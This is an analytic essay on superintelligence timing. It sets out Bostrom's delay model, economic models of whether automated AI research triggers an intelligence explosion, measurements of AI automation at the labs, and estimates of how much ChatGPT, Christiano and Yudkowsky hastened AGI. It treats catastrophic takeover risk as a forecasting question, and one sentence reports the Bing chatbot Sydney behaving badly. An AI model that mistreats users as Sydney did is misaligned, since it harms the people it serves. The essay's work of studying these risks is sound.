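About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion people. If a successful superintelligence would end nearly all death, delaying it by a year would mean losing about that many lives. The delay would save lives on balance only if it cut the chance that superintelligence kills everyone by about 0.75 percentage points. The exact threshold is slightly lower, because people who die during the wait lose nothing if the superintelligence would have killed them anyway. If the initial risk is 20 per cent, the delay has to reduce it to about 19.4 per cent.

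A year's delay easily meets this threshold if safety work is going well. In the earlier illustration, where safety needs anything from zero to 25 years of sequential work, each extra year added four percentage points to the chance of finishing in time. If people's survival depends on finishing, a year's delay saves, on average, about five times as many lives as it loses, even counting only people now alive. But if a superintelligence would probably be safe anyway and another year of work would barely change the risk, the delay loses close to 62 million lives for almost no benefit.

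The break-even figure rests on several assumptions, and most of them make delay look more expensive than it may be:

- A successful superintelligence ends nearly all death immediately and for everyone. If it saved only half of those who would die in its first year, the bar would fall by about half.
- No other medical advance would save the same people.
- Failure kills everyone. If it killed only some people, haste would look better. If it left them in permanent servitude, haste would look worse.
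- Every present life counts equally, and people who are not yet born count for nothing.
- The delay has no side effects, such as a war or an overhang. This is the assumption that most favours delay.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Bostrom worked out how long to wait under different conditions. His simplest formula for the best delay is t = (1/r) ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]. Here p is the chance of catastrophe at the start, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1 in 40) and m₁ is the rate afterwards (1 in 1,400). When the part inside the square brackets is 1 or less, he would launch at once. Working through the formula gives these delays:

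| Initial risk | Risk falls 2% a year | Risk falls 20% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 3.2 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 7.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 19.7 years | 9.4 years | 1.9 years |

The percentages in the top row are relative, so a 20 per cent fall takes a 50 per cent risk to 40 per cent. The longest delays come when safety work moves at an intermediate speed or the initial risk is extreme. Very fast safety work makes a long wait unnecessary, while very slow work usually reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths during the wait. The waits grew somewhat longer when Bostrom gave less weight to the distant future or assumed that people were more averse to risk. They became shorter when he assumed that life after superintelligence would be twice as good.

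His death rate overstates how many people would die during a short delay. One in 40 is 2.5 per cent a year, more than three times the share of people who die each year. He chose it to match an average of 40 remaining years, but most of those deaths come later, as today's young people grow old, so his figure is more reasonable for delays of several decades. The difference matters in borderline cases. At an initial risk of 20 per cent, under his formula, waiting is better only if safety work cuts the risk by more than about 9 per cent a year. With the actual death rate, anything above about 3 per cent is enough.

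In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advised readers not to fixate on the numbers. He had planned to add an analysis that counted future generations, but he set it aside and said he might never write it.

### Who bears the risk

The case for waiting varies greatly from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old has well under a 0.1 per cent chance of dying this year, so almost any reduction in the risk from AGI makes a year's wait worthwhile. For a patient with a 10 per cent chance of dying this year, the wait has to cut a 20 per cent risk by about nine points. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour more speed. But launching earlier for the patient's sake would also put the 20-year-old's life at risk without their consent.

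In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit made a related complaint that Bostrom's surgery analogy ignores the patient's wishes and lets a planner who counts years of life decide whether to operate. Kulveit noted that people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people may want to move faster for their parents' sake. This reply addresses the point about families better than the wish for humanity to continue.

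Another critic thought it made no sense to base public decisions on a view that is indifferent to extinction so long as present people do well. Bostrom answered that he does not fully endorse that view, but that it might be part of a more plausible one. He added that governments spend far more on living citizens than on distant generations. The critic accepted this but pointed out that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist.

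Kulveit expected people to cite the paper loosely as support for acceleration. In *Import AI 445*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) headed his summary "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". His next line mentioned that slowing down might make sense at the very end, but the heading omits the restriction to people now alive, without which the conclusion doesn't follow.

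Other readers asked why Bostrom did not compare superintelligence with ordinary medical research. He agreed that better longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. In the paper, he imagines that people become confident of a 90 per cent reduction in age-related decline within five years. A 50-year wait would then harm existing people less than a ten-year wait would now. AI systems weaker than AGI might help produce such medicine, which would give present people much of what they want from superintelligence without the risk of building it.

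### Hurrying first and pausing later

Bostrom recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to the point where AGI is possible and then perhaps pausing before full deployment. Like Christiano, he thinks time near the end is worth more. He expects safety progress to be very rapid for a few weeks or months once researchers have the actual system, then fairly fast for about a year, with diminishing returns after that. In many of his scenarios, it is therefore best to speed up before AGI and use some of the time saved for a pause afterwards.

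He also models safety tests, which let a developer launch sooner after good results and wait longer after bad ones. The tests he imagines can tell a terrible system from a passable one, but usually cannot tell a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe from a 20 per cent risk. In a world of 8.2 billion people, that difference amounts to 820 million expected deaths, more than the number of people who die from all causes in a decade.

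The advice to hurry depends heavily on the assumption that safety research will progress rapidly after AGI. A developer that hurries and then does not pause has given up early safety work for nothing. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leader uses up its own lead, because such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he concedes that any lead is now only a few months, and he lists more than a dozen ways a badly run pause could backfire. If takeoff is hard, the developer would have to stop the system from improving itself as well as delay its release. Otherwise, the researchers would soon be testing a system quite different from the one they began studying.

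## Whether automated AI research would cause a hard takeoff

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated hard takeoff with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought that one project might build an AI able to improve itself, and that its gains could compound until it surpassed the rest of the world. Hanson expected AI to advance as other industries do, through many small improvements at many firms. He doubted that any firm could get far ahead of the whole economy, because firms copy one another's methods, buy one another's products and hire one another's staff.

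Hanson thought the world economy might come to double in a month or less, by analogy with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether a single system could take off alone. That depends on how much further improvement an AI gets out of each improvement it makes, which nobody could measure in 2008. If it gets a lot, a company could get far ahead of its rivals using only its own computers. If it gets little, the company also needs more chips, data and money from the rest of the economy, and its rivals can get those too.

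Economists have since modeled both possibilities mathematically. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish a "core" loop, in which better AI finds better algorithms that make better AI, from economic loops, in which better AI earns money that pays for more chips and data. The core loop can run inside one company and is close to what Yudkowsky had in mind, while the economic loops are closer to Hanson's picture. They also point out that the core loop would not cause an intelligence explosion if the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than the machines' ability to find them, which corrects Good's claim that it "unquestionably" would.

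### How r determines whether progress speeds up

Economists summarise that contest with a number, r, called the returns to research effort. It is how many times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done makes the software four times as efficient. If r is a half, researchers have to quadruple the total to double the efficiency.

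Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. When the software doubles in efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, because cumulative effort has to grow by that factor. Twice as many researchers do that work in half the time, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

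When r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 1.6 times as much work as the last, but twice as many researchers are doing it, so it takes only 0.79 times as long. When r is 1, the work and the number of researchers both double, so each doubling takes as long as the last. When r is 0.8, the work grows faster than the number of researchers, so progress slows down even though AI is doing all the research.

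The table is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that the first doubling takes six months, that r never changes and that twice as many researchers always get twice as much done:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 29 months | 148 months |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 60 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | 3 weeks | 26 months |
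| 3 | 0.63 times | 3 days | 16 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. Whether the doublings take two years or twelve depends on a fairly small difference in r.

### What researchers have estimated

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* relies on estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Alan Chan of GovAI wrote the paper with 21 co-authors, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. Ho and Whitfill compared past gains in three fields of AI research with the growth in the number of people publishing in each. Their central estimates ran from 1.2 to 1.9, all above 1, the threshold below which progress fades. But the 90 per cent intervals were 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so in two of the three fields the data are also compatible with a value below 1. Another group estimated r at 0.83 for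 computer chess.

Chan and colleagues use the averages of the Ho and Whitfill figures to calculate how fast AI progress would accelerate after full automation. Software gains alone now double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. Each later doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before, so after nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

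The 17-month estimate depends on r and on a number λ, which measures how much faster progress goes when more researchers work at the same time. If doubling the workforce doubles the pace, λ is 1. The averaged estimate of λ is 1.40, so doubling the workforce would more than double the pace. That looks high. Most economists expect less than a doubling, because people who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and the two other theoretical papers discussed below both cap λ at 1. With λ at 1 and r unchanged, the tenfold speed-up still takes less than two years (about 23 months), so the correction matters less than the uncertainty about r.

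In another respect, the calculation may be too cautious, because it starts from today's pace and full automation could itself produce a jump. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) each day. If a day of expert research takes half a million tokens, as in one set of tests, that would match the daily work of 20 million researchers. They assume that expert AI would cost no more to run than current models, and they allow for a tenfold error in either direction. Even the low end of that range, two million, is far more than the few thousand researchers that such a company employs.

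Past data may also give the wrong r for a world of automated research. The number of published authors is a crude measure of research effort. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and counting them would raise r. They also measure how much computing power it takes to train a model, although the size of an automated workforce depends on how much it takes to run one. Most seriously, computing power grew very fast throughout the period, so some of the gains credited to better software may have depended on bigger computers.

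*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives an example of this last problem. Researchers who retrained old models with and without particular innovations accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. Innovations that pay off only at large scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of 2.6. If future innovations follow the same pattern, a company with a fixed stock of chips would soon run out of gains. But as Cunningham and colleagues point out, developers may have found mostly large-scale methods because they were scaling up and had little reason to look for others. Automated researchers limited to a fixed stock of chips would look for methods that work at that scale.

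### What could slow the loop

The limit that economists worry about most is the computing power needed for experiments. In 2024 OpenAI used about a tenth of its computing power for research and development on the final training of its models, and the rest on experiments. Even a million automated researchers would have to wait for the same machines to test their ideas. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments have to grow that way. Researchers can already predict some results at large scale from very small tests, and AI might get better at this, but some methods that work in small models fail in large ones.

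Data may also run short, since by 2028 the supply of new text on the internet will probably grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers at once. A computer can also quickly check many results in AI research, but far fewer in biology, where someone has to run the experiment and wait. So the loop could speed up AI research well before it makes AI much better at medicine or politics. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to easily checked tasks is more likely in the near term than a broad one. The limited kind would fall short of superintelligence, though a system that excelled only at programming and hacking could still be dangerous.

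AI may also be unable to do some parts of the research. The usual equations treat research labour as one quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, AI has to become capable of more research tasks and also do each task with less computing power.

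Making AI cheaper to run cannot make up for a failure to learn new tasks, or the reverse. If AI gets much cheaper to run but learns no new tasks, the work that only people can do limits progress. If it learns new tasks but gets no cheaper, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks, and the total supply of AI labour does not grow. Each kind of improvement therefore has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1.

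Tadepalli measures the growth in capability using METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and roughly half of that growth came from software rather than additional computing power. Tadepalli estimates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the research work still left to people. The resulting return is 3.45, well above the threshold, while the return for efficiency is only 1.07.

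Both returns are very uncertain. Tadepalli drew inputs at random from the range of published estimates 200,000 times, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of draws. This is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges reflect which studies exist and how much they disagree. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of draws. Published estimates of how fast efficiency improves range from about 9 per cent a year to more than threefold a year. An explosion occurred in 85 per cent of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency gains, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

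The model omits the computing power that experiments need, which probably makes an explosion look too likely. It also includes an AI with better judgement than any human researcher about which ideas to pursue only as a gain in efficiency, and in the model, AI never takes over all of the research. Both simplifications could make an explosion look less likely than it is.

### How long each cycle takes

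Each cycle of AI improving AI also takes time, since large training runs can last three months or more. If progress were ten times faster, what now takes a year would take less than half as long as one such run, so developers would have to shorten their runs or keep improving a model without retraining it from scratch.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of one cycle the generation time and thinks that other researchers have neglected it. He discusses a 1985 model in which AIs work on making computers faster. The first doubling in speed takes two years. The AIs then run on the faster computers, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and the speed becomes infinite by the end of the fourth year. This result requires cycles to keep getting shorter without limit. If every cycle takes at least a day, for example, only finitely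 many fit into four years, and progress stays finite however much each one achieves.

Ord thinks a minimum cycle time is very likely. Some cycles are already very short. An AI can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, for example. But such changes affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, and he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. Redesigning how a model trains takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. He finds it plausible that growth will speed up as AI takes over from people, settle at a much faster but steady exponential rate, and finally level off. That leaves far more middle ground than Yudkowsky's narrow "keyhole".

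A takeoff can still be hard without being infinite. If each generation of AI took three months to build and was ten times as capable as the last on some measure, AI would be 10,000 times as capable after a year, even though the cycles never got shorter. Ord has a good argument against the most extreme mathematics of an intelligence explosion, but it gives much less reason to think that a government that needs two years to pass a law could respond in time.

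### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen after full automation, whereas Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the partial automation of 2026 is enough. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any more people, chips or other outside inputs. It requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

- how much more efficient AI software becomes when research effort rises by 1 per cent, which they put at about 1 per cent because both had been roughly tripling each year;
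- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, for which they found almost no direct evidence;
- how much more capable AI becomes when its software gets more efficient, which they put at 6.5 on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks.

The product exceeds 1 only if the unknown number is more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional point on the index must add more than about 15 per cent to research effort. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make the company's research more than about 15 per cent more productive.

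When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a later survey Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. If that is right, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent, compounding to a factor of four. A self-sustaining loop would have needed a factor of more than nine. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but appears to be getting stronger.

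In a sceptical post on the missing intelligence explosion, published the same month, Naam puts the gap at five to ten times. That is closer to the economists' result than it sounds. Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If that is nearer the truth for AI research, each of the 16 points added only 2 to 4 per cent, and the loop would need to be roughly three and a half to seven times as strong. The size of the gap therefore depends largely on how far to trust people's estimates of their own productivity, which have a poor record. In a 2025 METR experiment, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, although the programmers believed the tools had sped them up.

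The threshold is uncertain too. The figure of 15 per cent assumes a return to research of 1, which corresponds roughly to an r of 1. At 1.5, near the middle of the range that Chan and colleagues report, the threshold falls to about 10 per cent, just above the figure Anthropic's staff claimed. The value of r could therefore determine whether the loop is nearly self-sustaining or far from it.

Crossing the threshold would not guarantee a long explosion either. AI may improve some parts of the work quickly and then run out of improvements to make. For example, if the low-level code that runs a model already uses half of the chips' capacity, no researcher can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which progress speeds up until the parts that AI cannot improve hold it back. From outside, the start of a spurt would look much like the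 start of a hard takeoff.

### What the companies and METR have measured

Anthropic reports that AI wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. It also reports that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1 per cent to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. It calculated that share by sorting its work on models into 378 kinds of task, weighting each by staff time and rating how far AI had automated it. Tadepalli notes that the company published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings.

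Research also doesn't speed up in proportion to the share of the work that AI does. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. At 90 per cent, it would go ten times as fast. Automation can therefore rise for a long time with little effect on the pace of progress and then have a large effect near the end, so the modest acceleration so far is weak evidence against a sharp one later.

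OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI programmers had grown a hundredfold in six months. The increase suggests that the company finds automated work useful, but it doesn't show how much more research gets done. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

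Evidence about the quality of AI's judgement is scarcer. Anthropic compared its models with its researchers at choosing what to do next in a research project. Models released in 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Sceptics expect such choices to be among the hardest tasks for AI. But Anthropic has an interest in the result, and choosing the next step in an existing project is easier than deciding which project to start.

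None of this amounts to a sustained doubling in the overall pace of AI progress. METR's finding that Anthropic had probably doubled its pace came closest to showing one, but it covered only well-specified tasks, where a narrow acceleration should show up first. Anthropic's share filing also implied that the company had not yet met its own definition of dramatic acceleration.

METR's time horizons doubled about every seven months at first and have doubled about every three months since 2024. Chan and colleagues note that if the recent trend continues, by mid-2028 AI will complete research projects that take a person several months. But the longest tasks in METR's tests take a person about 16 hours, so any longer time horizon is an extrapolation. Larger computers and more human researchers also contributed to the trend, so it could steepen even if AI did nothing to speed up AI research. Ord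 adds that even an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system never fails at the kinds of task in the test. The system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies and four others had previously. Nine were academics, and the other five came from the rest of industry and non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

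Seventeen people described much the same path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of a research project while people choose the direction, and eventually runs whole projects itself. Their predictions diverged after that point. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the frontier companies, who know more about the latest systems but also have more incentive to believe in them.

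The interviews are better evidence of how these researchers reason than of how common their views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only about one in seven accepted. They found many of the invitees through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through other participants, so people who consider the subject a waste of time were unlikely to be included. The interviews also took place before most of the automation that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026. Forecasters whom METR surveyed at about the same time were more cautious. The median estimate of the chance that the growth rate of "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029 was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among people with a strong forecasting record.

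Seventeen of those interviewed also expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the AI systems that are best at research for themselves. Their most common reason was that selling such a system would help competitors. Another was that a company with limited chips might gain more by using them for research than by serving customers. Other interviewees thought companies would have to release their best models to satisfy investors.

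Secrecy would weaken Hanson's argument, which relies on improvements spreading from firm to firm, because rivals can't buy an unreleased system and would struggle to copy it. Acceleration would widen the gap. If two companies are three months apart and both speed up tenfold, a lead that stays at three months would be worth two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Hanson may still be right that one company cannot outrun the whole world, since several companies are close together and all of them depend on outside suppliers for chips. But a takeoff could leave one company ahead of the others even if it didn't start with a single genius program.

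### Years, months or days

On Bostrom's scale, these models mostly predict a moderate takeoff, lasting months or years. The tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues calculate takes about a year and a half. In the earlier illustration, ten doublings take 26 months when r is 1.5 and 16 months even when r is 3, because the first few doublings take most of that time. Individual doublings may eventually take only days, but by then the software is hundreds of times as efficient as it was when AI took over the research.

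At an r of 1.5, all ten doublings would fit into a week only if the first took about a day and a half, compared with about four and a half months now. A sudden jump in the number of AI researchers could shorten the first doubling a good deal. If it took one month, all ten would take a little over four months. For them to take only days, AI would have to improve itself almost without long experiments or training runs, perhaps because it had found a completely different way to build AI. The economic models cannot exclude such a discovery, because they are fitted to today's methods.

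The number of doublings between AGI and superintelligence is also unknown. Three might be enough, in which case AI could reach superintelligence before the acceleration becomes dramatic. If it takes thirty, the process may run into physical limits or a shortage of data first. The models predict how fast software improves, but nobody has a reliable way to convert that into how much better an AI would be at science, persuasion or war.

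A takeoff lasting a year or two would still be hard if people spent most of that time working out whether it had begun. With the figures Chan and colleagues use, AI progress would reach twice today's pace about nine and a half months after full automation, and ten times today's pace less than eight months after that.

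## How much one developer changes the arrival date

Nobody can observe when AGI would have arrived without a given developer, so anyone estimating how much that developer hastens AGI has to guess what its staff, investors and rivals would otherwise have done.

A company's own research can be a misleading guide to how much the company changes AGI's arrival date. Many of its researchers would have done similar work elsewhere if the company had never existed, so its research output overstates its effect. But its products may also have persuaded other companies to spend billions of dollars on AI, and its research output doesn't include that effect.

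### A worked illustration

Suppose AGI needs a fixed amount of research, and the world's research effort grows at a continuous rate of 0.4 a year, or about 49 per cent annually. If effort starts at one unit a year, the world completes (e^(0.4T) − 1)/0.4 units by year T. If AGI is ten years away, it therefore needs about 134 units. A new developer that adds 10 per cent to all effort from now on gets the world to 134 units about three months sooner. Other changes have very different effects:

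| What the developer changes | How much sooner AGI arrives |
|---|---|
| Adds 10% to effort from now on | 3 months |
| Adds 10%, but other companies would have done half of that work | 6 weeks |
| Causes a 20% rise in effort that lasts only for the first year | 2 days |
| Lifts the growth rate to 0.5 for two years | 6 months |
| Lifts the growth rate to 0.5 until AGI arrives | 19 months |

The one-year rise hardly changes the arrival date. Effort at the end of the ten years is about 55 times today's, so the world then does in two days what the developer added in the first year. Faster growth matters much more because it compounds. A developer whose success attracts enough investors to raise the growth rate permanently to 0.5 hastens AGI by more than six times as much as one that only adds its own 10 per cent.

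The illustration assumes that all research is interchangeable and that money can always buy more of it. Shortages of chips or good ideas would shrink every figure in the table. Even so, it gives us a reason to check the historical record to see whether a developer's actions changed how fast everyone else's spending grew, and for how long.

### ChatGPT and the Claude that Anthropic held back

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a decision TIME attributes to Altman's belief in releasing AI gradually. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

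Oliver Habryka and Paul Christiano tried to estimate how much this hastened AGI in the discussion of Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Habryka thought ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano called that figure unreasonable until he learned that Habryka put total investment at $200 billion to $500 billion, of which $10 billion is 2 to 5 per cent. He then guessed that a rise of that size would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. In the illustration above, a lasting rise of 2 to 5 per cent brings AGI forward by about three to six weeks.

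Overall, Christiano thought AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He expected much of the new money to go directly into AGI research, where he guessed it would hasten AGI three to five times as much as other spending on AI. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race. If each month of lost preparation adds half a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, as in the earlier illustration, their estimates imply an added risk of between about a tenth of a percentage point and nearly two points.

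Christiano's figure is low because he thought investors would soon have noticed anyway that language models were already much better than most people realised. He expected this to happen at the latest by the release of GPT-4, which came about fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT brought the whole investment boom forward by fifteen weeks, it brought AGI forward by about as much, which is close to the top of Habryka's range. The effect could be larger if the race also made spending grow faster afterwards, or if GPT-4 would have attracted less attention without ChatGPT. Christiano himself thought ChatGPT became popular largely because OpenAI had designed it for conversation and made it easy for anyone to use.

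Both men thought the number of competitors might matter more than a difference of weeks in the arrival date. Habryka considered Google and Microsoft much less careful than the existing AGI laboratories, and expected regulation to be harder with both of them racing. Another reader suggested that such large companies might instead welcome rules that slowed everyone down, because they could afford to comply, unlike smaller rivals.

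If Anthropic had released its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 instead of keeping it for research, and Claude had caught on as ChatGPT did, the AI boom and AGI might both have come about half a year sooner. That is probably the longest delay Anthropic's restraint could have caused. The actual delay may be much shorter, since Anthropic might have offered Claude only to a few businesses, and few people might have noticed.

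Anthropic's restraint delayed the boom only until OpenAI released a popular chatbot. Likewise, OpenAI hastened the boom only by as long as another company, possibly Anthropic, would have taken to release one. The months Anthropic gained also came early, when, by Amodei's later account, researchers could learn little about alignment from the models they had.

### Christiano's estimate of his own effect

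Christiano wrote the post to defend his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Safety researchers developed the method partly as a first step towards supervising stronger systems. Critics said RLHF had made language models useful enough to sell.

In a footnote, Christiano guessed that he was among the hundred people who had done most to speed up AI in those years, but not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by "a few tenths of a percent" and brought powerful AI forward by "a few days". The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of three years is a little over three days. He called them wild guesses, and they cover his part in training early language models as well as his work on RLHF.

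He had two main reasons for thinking the effect was small: a simpler method, training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well at the time, and someone else would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. He believed that John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI he credited with building ChatGPT, would have found RLHF or something equally good without him.

Habryka disputed both claims. He knew of no capabilities-focused lab that had set up RLHF on its own except Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI. He added that Schulman cared about safety and might have held back if Christiano had warned him that the work would speed up commercialisation. Habryka also cited Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to Bing in early 2023, which behaved so badly that he considered it commercially unviable. One commenter had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. Christiano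 replied that Microsoft had simply trained it poorly, because Sydney kept repeating itself and older models trained without RLHF did not. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained Sydney, so the example is weak evidence for either side.

Another reader objected that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had achieved nothing for safety either. Christiano replied that "Doing things sooner matters a lot", and that most scientific work has its effect this way. This is right, but it means he has to discount the benefits by as much as the harm. If he made RLHF arrive a year early, safety researchers could build on it and companies could sell it a year sooner.

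Christiano also conceded that researchers might have lost little by waiting for someone else to develop RLHF, because more advanced methods, such as debate between AI systems, turned out to need models roughly a hundred times larger than he had expected. But he thought his critics were wrong to focus on RLHF, and that a better complaint was that people motivated by safety had helped to train large language models at all. That complaint applies to many other people, including Amodei, who was his manager at OpenAI.

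### Whether Yudkowsky's warnings hastened AGI

In early 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) suggests Altman may have been trolling. Yudkowsky had recently said that he cried alone at night after OpenAI's launch because he thought humanity had chosen badly.

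Some history supports Altman's remark. Alton reports in *The end is nigh* that Altman has called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, and that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. That funder was Peter Thiel. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, describes how Yudkowsky, who at first wanted to hasten superintelligence, shaped Thiel's early investments in AI and inspired one of DeepMind's founders. Thiel later discussed DeepMind's progress with Altman. Without DeepMind, Altman would have had less reason to propose a rival to Google in 2015.

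It is hard to say how much of the resulting speed-up to attribute to Yudkowsky. Christiano had complained that if people credited every cause of the AI boom as generously as Habryka credited ChatGPT, the effects would add up to far more than the whole boom. A reader replied that this can happen even when each cause is credited correctly. If two people found a company that neither would have founded alone, removing either founder prevents the company, so each is responsible for all of it. Yudkowsky may have been essential to OpenAI's founding in this sense, and so were Altman, Musk and Sutskever. Altman would have to show that removing Yudkowsky would have changed AGI's arrival date more than removing anyone else, including Altman himself.

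Some of the important steps would have happened without any of them. Christiano noted that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from ordinary language researchers at Google. Alec Radford at OpenAI then had the idea of training transformers to predict large amounts of text, which Christiano thought was a natural next step unrelated to safety. But OpenAI's founders were partly reacting to fears about AI. Without OpenAI, somebody else would probably have taken the same step, perhaps a year or two later and with less money to scale it up.

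OpenAI's founding also raised what its rivals had to spend. Musk wanted the founders to announce $1 billion because $100 million would sound "hopeless" compared with the budgets of Google and Facebook. In a message in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, Brockman says the company raised each founding employee's salary from $175,000 to $275,000 the day after the launch, to protect against counteroffers from DeepMind. Paying the same few researchers more does not itself produce more research, so it hastens AGI only if it draws new people into the field, who need several years of training.

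Yudkowsky's warnings also had effects in the other direction, since they helped create the field of AI safety. Altman is therefore plausibly right about Yudkowsky's influence, but how much it changed the arrival date is nearly impossible to check. His claim also raises a problem for people who resign from laboratories to spread the alarm, because telling the public that a technology could transform the world may frighten some listeners into wanting a treaty and convince others to invest.

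### How closely rivals follow the leader

Developers often argue that they have little effect on the arrival date because a rival is only a few months behind. The gaps are indeed small. Within 24 days in late 2025, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI released models that scored 154, 150 and 152 on the capabilities index kept by the research institute Epoch AI. The four-point gap between the highest and lowest scores represents less than five months of progress at the average pace since GPT-4, and the margins of error are too wide to rank the three models with certainty.

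Models that anyone can download are also not far behind. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 finding that these open models lag the best closed ones by four months. Shayne Longpre, who studies AI policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fast Company Middle East that the lag is about three to six months. Epoch also found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The range is wide partly because companies release models at irregular intervals, and the lag grows until a follower's next release reduces it.

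The choice of tests matters too. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its open model Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published 35 benchmark results. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, but the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Moonshot chose the tests, so even these results may overstate how well its model performs against the others.

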